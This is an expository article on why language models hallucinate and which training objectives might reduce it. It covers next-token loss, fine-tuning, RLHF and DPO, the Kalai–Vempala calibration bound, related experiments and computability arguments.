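# Training objectives for reducing hallucination beyond next-token prediction and preference tuning

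## What counts as a hallucination and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible string of text and writes by drawing from those probabilities, one word fragment at a time. People use these models to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. The models also make false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, in the same fluent and confident prose as true ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also counts fabricated content that has no reliable basis, even if it happens to be true. Together, these definitions make a hallucination a plausible output that is false or unsupported and that the model presents as true.

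Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, then on example prompts with good answers, and finally on people's preferences between answers. Each step has an objective, a formula whose value training makes as small or as large as possible. Most arguments about hallucination depend on what these formulas contain.

### Valid and invalid outputs

Suppose someone asks a model for the birthday of a little-known person. Ignoring leap years, the model can answer with the right date, one of 364 wrong dates, or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's statement, divides the plausible responses to such a question into a valid set $\mathcal{V}$ and an error set $\mathcal{E}$, whose members are invalid outputs. The right date and "I don't know" belong to $\mathcal{V}$, and the 364 wrong dates make up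 $\mathcal{E}$. A response such as "I don't know", given in place of a claim, is an abstention. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Because abstention counts as a valid answer, a model that output "I don't know" to every prompt would never err, but it would be useless. Theorists therefore distinguish validity, which means never producing an invalid output, from breadth, which means being able to produce the full range of valid ones. Much of the theoretical literature calls validity "consistency". Some invalid outputs, such as a misspelt greeting, are errors but not hallucinations, because they mislead no one.

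Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, distinguish factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the user's instruction, a text the user supplied, or the rest of the answer. Crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone is a factuality hallucination. A summary that places the source of the Nile in the mountains of central Africa is a faithfulness hallucination if the supplied passage places it in the Great Lakes region. A reader can catch the Nile error by comparing the summary with the passage, but catching the Edison error takes outside knowledge, so the two types are not equally easy to train against. The older labels "intrinsic" (contradicting the source) and "extrinsic" are used less consistently. Kalai and colleagues call a hallucination extrinsic if it contradicts the training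 data or reality, while Huang and colleagues use the term for output that can't be verified from the available sources.

### Predicting text

In the first step, pretraining, developers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They then adjust the model so that it gives high probability to each token, given the tokens before it. This is next-token prediction, and the model that comes out of it, before any tuning, is the base model. For a corpus $S$ of $N$ texts, Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, gives the loss, the quantity that training reduces, in a form equivalent to

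$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x\in S}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|x|}\log\frac{1}{P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns. In a text $x$ of $|x|$ tokens, $x_t$ is the $t$-th token and $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it.

Two short steps show what this loss amounts to. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the earlier ones, so the inner sum is simply $-\log P_\theta(x)$. Minimising $\mathcal{L}$ therefore means choosing the parameters under which the corpus is most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. Now let $\hat P$ be the distribution of the corpus itself: each of the $N$ texts has probability $1/N$ and every other string has zero. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard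 measure of how far one distribution lies from another, is then

$$D(\hat P \,\|\, P_\theta) = \sum_x \hat P(x)\log\frac{\hat P(x)}{P_\theta(x)} = -H(\hat P) + \mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

The entropy $H(\hat P)$ depends only on the corpus, so any change to the model that lowers the loss lowers the divergence by the same amount. This is the forward KL divergence, because its first argument is the data distribution and its second is the model's.

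Swapping the two distributions gives a different quantity. In the forward version, each term is weighted by $\hat P(x)$. If a text occurs in the corpus and the model gives it almost no probability, the ratio inside the logarithm becomes very large and the loss rises. If a text does not occur in the corpus, its weight is zero and its term vanishes, however probable the model makes it. Probability outside the data still raises the loss indirectly, because probabilities add up to one and whatever goes to invented sentences must come from the real ones. Aboulalaâ's conclusion that the objective puts no penalty on such probability is therefore right for each term but slightly too strong for the sum. This indirect penalty can be small, however. Suppose the corpus consists of a hundred equally frequent true sentences. A model that puts 5% of its probability on invented sentences and divides the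 rest evenly among the hundred has a loss about 0.05 above the minimum (in natural logarithms). A model that puts no probability on invented sentences but gives one true sentence a millionth of its share has a loss about 0.13 above the minimum, and that figure grows without limit as the sentence's probability goes to zero.

This tolerance also makes the models useful. A model that matched $\hat P$ exactly could only recite its corpus. To write anything new, it must assign probability to strings outside the corpus, some true and some false, and the loss has no term that separates the two. OpenAI notes that pretraining text carries no true or false labels and provides only examples of fluent language. Those examples may also mislead. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. Developers want a model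 to have information about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. A model that faithfully predicted what people write would assert it about that often.

The loss does encourage accuracy about frequencies, but "calibration" has two senses. A model has distributional calibration when the probabilities it gives to groups of texts match how often those groups occur in the training distribution. It has confidence calibration when the confidence it states in its answers matches how often they are right. Aboulalaâ stresses that the first does not guarantee the second, because a probability of 0.7 for a token is an estimate of how often that token comes next, and a false sentence may well be a common continuation. The next section covers a lower bound on the errors of base models that Kalai and colleagues derive from distributional calibration.

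### Tuning on chosen answers and on preferences

A base model continues text, and a user who types a question wants an answer. Instruction tuning closes much of this gap with further training on prompts paired with desired answers. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this kind, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and tuned the model on some 13,000 prompts with answers that the contractors had written. The formula is the old one on new data:

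$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the chosen answer, $\mathcal{D}$ the collection of pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ an average, and $\pi_\theta$ the model (the tuning literature writes $\pi$, for "policy", where the pretraining literature writes $P$). SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the usual technical name. This is again maximum likelihood and again a forward KL divergence, now from the contractors' answers to the model. Truth enters only through the choice of answers: if a contractor wrote a false one, the same loss would make it more probable.

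Preference tuning starts from the observation that people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. The model produces two answers to a prompt $x$, and a person marks one as preferred ($y_w$) and the other as rejected ($y_l$). A common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Developers fit a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, to these comparisons. They then tune the language model to earn high reward, a procedure with the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

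$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a fixed copy of the instruction-tuned model, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from it. The model being trained now comes first in the divergence, so the penalty falls on answers that have high probability under that model and low probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model among answers that the reward model can score accurately and stops the output from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

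The exact solution to this problem is a model that gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so tuning reweights what the reference model already does. If the reference model is ten times as likely to guess a birthday as to abstain, then at $\beta=0.1$ abstaining needs about 0.23 more reward than guessing for the two to become equally likely.

Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to do without a separate reward model. They rearranged it to express the reward through the two models' probabilities, leaving one awkward normalising term that depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, that term cancels, and what remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

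$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\Big(1+e^{-\beta(\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l))}\Big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, $\rho(y)$ measures how far tuning has raised the probability of an answer above its level in the reference model, and the other symbols are defined as before. The bracket is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers $y_w$, with $\beta\rho$ as the reward. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

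Both forms of preference tuning can therefore use a false answer as an example of what to avoid, which the likelihood loss cannot do. Whether they do depends on the people comparing the answers, because the label records which answer a person preferred. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs, against 41% for GPT-3, the model from which they started. A labeller can catch such errors by reading the prompt, but InstructGPT still made up facts on other tasks.

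Developers have since added reinforcement learning from a computed reward, which replaces the reward model with a verifier. A verifier is any person, program, search system or model that judges whether an output is valid or true. Here it is a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or tests whether the text obeys a stated constraint. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for tuning open models, keeps the RLHF objective but sets the reward to a fixed positive number if the answer is correct and to zero otherwise. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) uses the same form, with a reward of one for a correct answer. *Tulu 3* applies this training after preference tuning, on roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and exact instruction following. Its smaller model's score rose from 84.3 to 87.6 on a test of school mathematics and fell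 from 56.1 to 55.0 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The drop is small, but these results give no sign that rewarding correct mathematics improves accuracy on facts the verifier never checked. Advocates of rewarding models for admitting ignorance object that a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero.

### Counting errors and abstentions

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that each have one indisputable answer. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted (an abstention). If a model gives $C$ correct answers, $W$ incorrect answers and $A$ abstentions on $n$ questions, its accuracy is $C/n$, its error rate is $W/n$ and its abstention rate is $A/n$. Its coverage, the share of questions it attempts, is $(C+W)/n$. For long answers,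 coverage means the share of relevant facts the answer states, since a model may omit facts without abstaining.

Two invented models on ten questions show why accuracy alone says little about hallucination.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | 6 | 1 |
| Abstained | 0 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Error rate | 60% | 10% |
| Abstention rate | 0% | 50% |
| Coverage | 100% | 50% |
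| Correct among attempted | 40% | 80% |

Ranking by accuracy would place these two models level, although A makes six times as many false statements as B. Real models come close to this. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reported that its o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate but makes almost three times as many errors.

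The error rate is not enough on its own either, because a model can bring it to zero by never answering. SimpleQA therefore also has a combined score, which *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of hallucination tests, describes as the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Model A scores 40% on this measure and model B about 53%. The "not attempted" grade includes vague replies as well as answers like "I don't know". *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025), which follows the same scheme, gives this grade to any response that omits part of the reference answer without contradicting it.

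### The question in dispute

Researchers disagree over whether next-token prediction, instruction tuning and preference tuning can together prevent invalid outputs while keeping the model useful, or whether training needs some other objective. Some theorists hold that learning to predict text makes some errors unavoidable, even when the corpus contains no falsehoods. Others hold that a model needs examples of invalid text as well as valid text to achieve both validity and breadth. Many who work on tuning expect better instruction and preference data to remove most hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues blame grading in which a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it, and want models to earn credit for admitting what they do not know. Other researchers propose training with a verifier that checks each claim against evidence. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026)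 criticizes current objectives for mostly scoring each input separately, and proposes scoring related answers together to train for self-consistency, which is the agreement among a model's answers to related questions. The most far-reaching proposal is to change pretraining so that the base model no longer learns from the next-token loss alone.

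## The view that learning to predict text makes some errors unavoidable

False statements in the training text can cause hallucination, but Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model which predicts text well must produce certain kinds of falsehood at a predictable rate even if every document in its corpus is true. Their proof relies on distributional calibration, so it mainly applies to base models.

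### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and Vempala call a fact arbitrary if a model can't work it out from documents that don't mention it. One of their examples is what a named woman ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where. They use "factoid" for any plausible statement of this kind, true or false. An inequality such as 572 < 120523 is systematic, because a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can check it without having seen it.

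To isolate the effect of prediction, they assume that each training document comes independently from one fixed distribution and contains at most one factoid, which is always true, and that the model writes without a prompt. Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier, so errors should be at least as common in practice. They concede that this might not always hold, for example if having several facts in one document helps a model avoid mistakes.

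How often the model must err depends on the missing mass, which is the probability that a new document states a fact that no training document stated. The missing mass can't be observed directly, but the Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives a good approximation. The estimate is the share of training documents whose fact occurs exactly once in the corpus. This works because a document removed from the corpus can stand in for a new one, and its fact is absent from the remaining documents exactly when it occurred only once. In a corpus of ten documents where one fact occurs four times, another three times and three others once each, the estimate is 3/10. Kalai and Vempala call this share the monofact rate.

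A model is calibrated if, when all factoids are grouped by the probability the model gives them, each group's total probability matches how often its members appear in the training distribution. If 30% of new documents would state a fact absent from the training data, a calibrated model must give at least roughly 30% of its probability to factoids absent from that data. The model cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

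The formal bound holds with probability at least 99% over the draw of the world and the corpus:

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\text{Mis}-\frac{300\,|F|}{|H|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the monofact rate, $F$ and $H$ are the sets of true and false factoids, $n$ is the number of documents, and Mis is the model's miscalibration, from 0 to 1. The bound also needs a regularity assumption, which in its simplest form is that all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true, given the corpus.

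In general, this lower bound on the error rate cannot be improved much. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that divides a share $\widehat{MF}$ of its probability evenly among the unseen factoids and the rest evenly among the facts in the corpus. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is at most the monofact rate. They admit that the algorithm is neither efficient nor a good language model, but it shows that calibration alone does not require a higher error rate.

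The term $300\,|F|/|H|$ is negligible for lunches, because there are so many false combinations of person, place and food. It is large for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the term is about 0.82, and the bound is uninformative unless more than 82% of the birthday statements in the corpus are the only one about that person. At a confidence of 90% instead of 99%, the term falls to about 0.08.

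### From writing valid text to recognising it

Kalai and colleagues later derived a stronger and more general bound by comparing the task of writing valid text with the task of recognising it, which they call Is-It-Valid. Recognition seems easier, because writing without error in effect requires rejecting every invalid alternative.

Let $\mathcal V$ and $\mathcal E$ be the sets of valid and invalid strings from the previous section, and suppose the training distribution $p$ contains only valid strings. Consider a classification task in which each string comes from $p$ with probability 1/2 and otherwise from a uniform draw over $\mathcal E$. The task is to decide whether the string is valid. Any language model $\hat p$ can serve as the classifier if we label a string $x$ valid when $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal E|$ and invalid otherwise. This threshold is natural because it compares the model's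 probability of producing $x$ with the probability of each invalid string in the uniform draw.

Let $\mathcal A$ be the set of strings above the threshold and $\mathcal B$ the set of strings at or below it. The classifier is wrong about invalid strings in $\mathcal A$ and valid strings in $\mathcal B$. In the 50/50 mix an invalid string has probability $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ and a valid one has probability $p(x)/2$, so the misclassification rate satisfies

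$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = \frac{|\mathcal A\cap\mathcal E|}{|\mathcal E|} + p(\mathcal B).$$

The aim is to show that each term on the right implies that the model writes invalid strings. Above the threshold, every invalid string in $\mathcal A$ has model probability greater than $1/|\mathcal E|$, so the model writes strings from $\mathcal A\cap\mathcal E$ with probability at least $|\mathcal A\cap\mathcal E|/|\mathcal E|$.

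Below the threshold, the argument needs a measure of calibration. Define $\delta = |\hat p(\mathcal A)-p(\mathcal A)|$, the gap between how often the model writes strings from $\mathcal A$ and how often the training distribution contains them. Since probabilities add up to one, the gap for $\mathcal B$ is the same, and $\hat p(\mathcal B)\ge p(\mathcal B)-\delta$. Some of this probability may go to valid strings, but there are at most $|\mathcal V|$ of them in $\mathcal B$, each with probability at most $1/|\mathcal E|$. Whatever remains must go to invalid strings:

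$$\hat p(\mathcal B\cap\mathcal E)\;\ge\; p(\mathcal B)-\delta-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}.$$

Adding the two parts gives the bound on the error rate, the probability that the model writes an invalid string:

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta.$$

Models that never err show what $\delta$ does in this formula. A model that recites random documents from a truthful corpus writes nothing false. But as a classifier, it rejects every valid string missing from the corpus, so $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ equals the missing mass. Its $\delta$ also equals the missing mass, because the model puts all its probability on strings that make up only part of the distribution. The two terms cancel, so the bound permits zero errors. The same happens with a model that always abstains. Both models avoid errors by departing from the distribution they were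 supposed to learn, and both lose breadth. The next section discusses this conflict between avoiding errors and keeping breadth.

### Why pretraining keeps the gap small

The next-token loss pushes $\delta$ towards zero. Suppose a model multiplies the probability of every string in $\mathcal A$ by a factor $s$ and then rescales everything so that the total is one. Its average loss on text from $p$ changes by

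$$\log\big(1+(s-1)\,\hat p(\mathcal A)\big)-p(\mathcal A)\log s.$$

The derivative of this expression at $s=1$ is $\hat p(\mathcal A)-p(\mathcal A)$, whose absolute value is $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, changing $s$ slightly in one direction lowers the loss, so the model has not reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues conclude that any model flexible enough to approximate this rescaling should end pretraining with a small $\delta$.

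This loss is an average over the whole distribution, not over the corpus. The reciting model has the lowest possible loss on its corpus but still has a large $\delta$. The conclusion therefore applies to models that predict new text well, which is what developers want from pretraining.

As evidence, both papers reprint a pair of charts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report. The pretrained model's probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those options were right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. This is suggestive, but Kalai and Vempala note that choosing among four options differs from writing freely, and that calibration over the facts in free text is intractable to measure for many models.

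### Questions, abstentions and birthdays

Since people mostly use models by asking them questions, Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to prompts. Each prompt $c$ has its own sets $\mathcal V_c$ and $\mathcal E_c$ of valid and invalid responses, the threshold becomes $1/\min_c|\mathcal E_c|$, and the bound becomes

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{\max_c|\mathcal V_c|}{\min_c|\mathcal E_c|}-\delta.$$

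They then applied it to arbitrary facts. In their model of such facts, each prompt has a single right answer, which chance picks from a set of possible answers, independently of all other prompts. The training text gives either the right answer or an abstention. The singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number of prompts that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number $N$ of training examples. It is the monofact rate with abstentions left out of the count of singletons. With probability at least 99%, every learning algorithm then produces a model with

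$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{K}-\varepsilon_N-\delta,\qquad \varepsilon_N=\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}.$$

Here $K$ is the smallest number of invalid responses that any prompt has, and $\varepsilon_N$ corrects for the limited size of the training sample.

The trained model cannot depend on answers that the training text never gave, so the proof can treat those answers as if they were picked at random after training. On prompts with such answers, the classifier can do no better than a coin toss. Twice its misclassification rate is therefore at least about the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. The 2 in the first correction is the number of valid responses, which are the right answer and "I don't know".

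For birthdays, $|\mathcal E_c|=364$, so the first correction is only 0.0055. The second correction depends on the amount of data. If the singleton rate is 20% and $\delta$ is zero, the bound is as follows.

| Training examples $N$ | Sampling correction | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | none (below zero) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
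| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

With 100 million examples, a perfectly calibrated model must therefore give a false birthday in at least 18% of its responses. Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient algorithm with $\delta=0$ whose error rate, on the same figures, is at most about 20.1%, so no perfectly calibrated model could do much better.

The efficient algorithm memorises every birthday in its training data, including those that appear only once (singletons), and all its errors concern people whose birthdays are missing from that data. The number of singletons just indicates how many such people there are. Real models may do worse than the bound, since they are not guaranteed to memorise a fact that appears once.

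The same example shows why pretraining discourages abstention. A model that answered for the people it had seen and abstained on everyone else would make no errors, and its $\delta$ would be about 0.20. But a new obituary states the birthday, which its writer knows, and the loss measures how well the model predicted that date. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss on the date is $\ln 365$, or about 5.9. If it puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the dates, its loss is about 10.5. Training on text by people who know the facts therefore teaches a model to make specific claims, whether or not it has any basis for them.

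### What the bound leaves open

The argument does not imply that errors are unavoidable for facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala suggest that half of all posts about people's lunches might state a fact that occurs only once, in which case a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it described. But authors, universities and indexes all repeat the titles of publications, so the monofact rate does not explain invented references, which are among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suspect that limited capacity is the cause, because a model has to fit many other facts into the same parameters.

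The singleton bound also does not apply to systematic facts, although the more general Is-It-Valid bound still can if the model is a poor fit for the task. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. When such a model has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", the "She" or "He" that began the sentence is no longer one of those two words, so the model is wrong half the time on an even mix of the two. Their modern example is counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and found one. A better model fixes this kind of error without losing calibration.

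The theorem's error rate is also an average over prompts from the training distribution. Users will see fewer errors than the bound indicates if they ask mainly about famous people, and may see more if they ask about their neighbours.

Most importantly for training objectives, the bound does not constrain a tuned model that has lost distributional calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a system made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and its $\delta$ is large. The earlier paper's claim that calibrated models must hallucinate therefore does not extend to uncalibrated ones. Instruction tuning can teach abstention by example and preference tuning can reward it, although the RLHF penalty for departing from the reference model discourages large changes. A later section discusses why models still guess after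 tuning.

### An experiment with controlled repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested these relationships by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year from the film database IMDb. A bigram model can easily join the first half of one true statement to the second half of another, so its errors look like small hallucinations. The researchers trained each model on 10,000 statements and varied how often facts repeated using Pareto distributions, in which a few facts occur very often and most occur rarely.

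As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The slope of one half is consistent with the theorem because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the monofact rate. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide to the direction of each effect and did not check it strictly.

They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by counting 312 of the 5,000 statements in a corpus twice. This halved hallucination in some cases, mostly where the monofact rate was high. The effect disappeared when they counted every statement twice, since that leaves the proportions unchanged.

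To test neural networks, the researchers wrote 10,000 synthetic biographies with seven attributes each, such as birth date, college and employer. They fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2 on samples with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. These models are small by current standards. GPT-2 has only a decoder, like most current chat models, while T5 also has an encoder that reads the input. At a monofact rate of about 28%, the researchers trained T5-Small normally for two-thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. Its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on prompted questions stayed about the same after the change, whereas a model trained normally throughout became slightly more accurate and kept hallucinating more.

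The result did not carry over to GPT-2. Late repetition made both GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Repetition at the start of training reduced their hallucinations by only 8–10%, and repetition at both ends had no effect on any model. The theorem does not imply uniform success, because it only sets a lower bound on the error rate. Miscalibration makes a lower error rate possible but does not guarantee one.

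The 40% figure also needs care because it counts errors in text the model generates freely, and a model can lower that count by repeating the few biographies it knows best. Miao and Kearns describe the mechanism similarly, as a shift of probability towards statements the model is confident in, and warn that it may favour the repeated facts. They found no loss of accuracy but did not test how much of the full range of biographies the model could still produce. The journal's named reviewers, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, appear to be Kalai and Vempala, so independent replication would be welcome.

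Repeating examples changes the training objective only slightly, because it keeps the next-token loss and gives some examples more weight. The experiment also casts some doubt on the routine removal of duplicates from training data. If duplicates reflect how often people state a fact, removing them makes well-attested facts appear only once.

### The argument from computability

Another argument for inevitability does not depend on calibration and would apply to any loss function. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct output, given by a computable function $f$. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from that of $f$ on at least one question.

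The models under consideration, at every stage of their training, can be listed as $h_0, h_1, h_2,\dots$, and all possible questions as $s_0, s_1, s_2,\dots$. If $f$ is defined so that its output on $s_0$ differs from the answer of $h_0$, its output on $s_1$ differs from the answer of $h_1$, and so on, then every model on the list is wrong at least once. If $f(s_i)$ instead differs from the answers of all the models from $h_0$ to $h_i$, then $h_k$ is wrong on $s_k and every question after it, so each model is wrong infinitely often. This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which he used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It works for any list that a program can generate, including a list of all models that run in polynomial time, as Xu and colleagues take all current models to do.

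The proof is sound, but its conclusion is weaker than the paper's title. The function $f$ is constructed only to make the models on the list fail, and nothing shows that it resembles anything people would ask. Xu and colleagues reply that the formal world is part of the real one, and they name natural problems that exceed the models' computing power. One is listing all strings of length $n$ over a two-letter alphabet, which takes time that doubles with each extra letter. Failing to print such a list is an error, but it is a stretch to call it a plausible falsehood. Xu and colleagues also accept that the theorem does not apply to a model that can get information about $f$ from an outside source, such as a search engine or a database.

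Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and strengthen it by constructing a single set of correct answers on which every computable model errs infinitely often. They argue that this doesn't matter in practice, because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. If users ask question $s_i$ with probability $2^{-(i+1)}$, a model that is right on the first twenty questions and wrong on all the others makes infinitely many errors, but the chance that a user's question gets a wrong answer is less than one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove that training can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the correct answers are, given enough good data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be.

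The result depends heavily on what counts as "enough good data". Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about the structure of the correct answers, so a learner can't infer one answer from another and must have seen most of the questions that people ask, which means the missing mass must be close to zero. Kalai and Vempala draw both the training documents and the fresh ones from the same distribution, so Suzuki and colleagues are wrong to set the theorem aside as a case in which the training distribution differs from the real one. The two results describe different amounts of data. For a fixed distribution, the missing mass shrinks towards zero as the corpus grows, but it may shrink very slowly. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once even as the dataset grows.

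Abstention changes the computability argument too. Xu and colleagues allow a model to decline any number of questions, and observe that once it answers an unseen question, some choice of $f$ makes the answer wrong, because they choose $f$ after the model has answered. The outcome is different if the facts are fixed in advance, as a standard example from computability theory shows. Suppose a model must predict whether a given computer program will print "yes" or "no", where every program in question eventually prints one of the two and stops. No model that always answers can be right about all of these programs, because one could write a program that runs the model on its own code and prints the opposite of the model's answer. Computability theorists therefore call the "yes" programs and the "no" programs computably inseparable.

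A model that is allowed to abstain can avoid every error on the same questions. It can run the program for a million steps, report the output if there is one, and otherwise say that it doesn't know. But any model that never errs on these questions must abstain on infinitely many that have a right answer. If it abstained on only finitely many of those, adding their answers by hand would produce the model just shown to be impossible.

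No training objective can remove both errors and abstentions on such questions, but the choice of objective can influence which a model produces. The calibration bound, unlike computability theory, gives a reason to prefer some objectives over others in this respect, because the next-token loss favours a guess wherever the training text states a fact that the model cannot know.

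## The view that avoiding invalid outputs requires examples of what is invalid

The calibration bound leaves open whether a model can avoid errors by giving up distributional calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved under two assumptions from Kalai and Vempala that any model that puts probability on statements outside its corpus hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. The assumptions are that true statements are a tiny share of all plausible ones, and that the corpus gives no hint as to which unseen statements are true.

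This argument depends heavily on the assumption about hints. Real text has patterns, and someone who has read many correct sums can tell whether a new one is right. Several learning theorists have therefore studied what a learner can get from valid examples when there are patterns to find. They found that for most collections of possible patterns, valid examples are enough to produce some new valid strings but not the full range of them, and that adding examples of invalid strings makes the full range achievable.

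### A game with valid strings only

Most of this work builds on generation in the limit, a model that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. It is a game between a learner and an adversary, who both know a list of candidate languages. A language here is an infinite set of strings, representing the statements that would be valid if the world were a certain way. The adversary secretly picks a language $K$ from the list and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in $K$ eventually appears. After each one, the learner must output a string it has not yet seen, and it gets no feedback on whether that output is valid. The learner succeeds if all its outputs from some point on belong to $K$.

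Suppose the strings are whole numbers and the candidate languages are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. A learner given 12, 30 and 18 can compute their greatest common divisor, 6, and safely output 24. The divisor can only fall as more numbers appear, and it reaches its final value once the adversary shows the smallest number in $K$. If the learner always guesses that $K$ is the multiples of the current divisor, its guess is right from then on. It may never be able to confirm this, because numbers that are all multiples of 6 are also multiples of 3. Settling on the right language in this way is called identification in the limit, which E. Mark Gold studied in 1967, and it is a stronger achievement than generation.

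Suppose the candidates are the set of all whole numbers and, for each number $s$, the set of all whole numbers except $s$. Generation is still easy, because at most one number is invalid and a learner that never repeats itself can output it only once. Identification is impossible because the adversary can hold back one number until the learner concludes that $K$ excludes it, then show that number and hold back another. If the learner never reaches that conclusion about some held-back number, that number is invalid and the learner is wrong. If it always does, the adversary eventually shows every number, and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

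Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that identification is possible exactly when each candidate language has a finite "tell-tale" set of members that no smaller candidate inside it fully contains. In the second example, the set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers also fits inside "all except $s$" for some $s$. Most interesting lists of candidate languages fail Angluin's condition.

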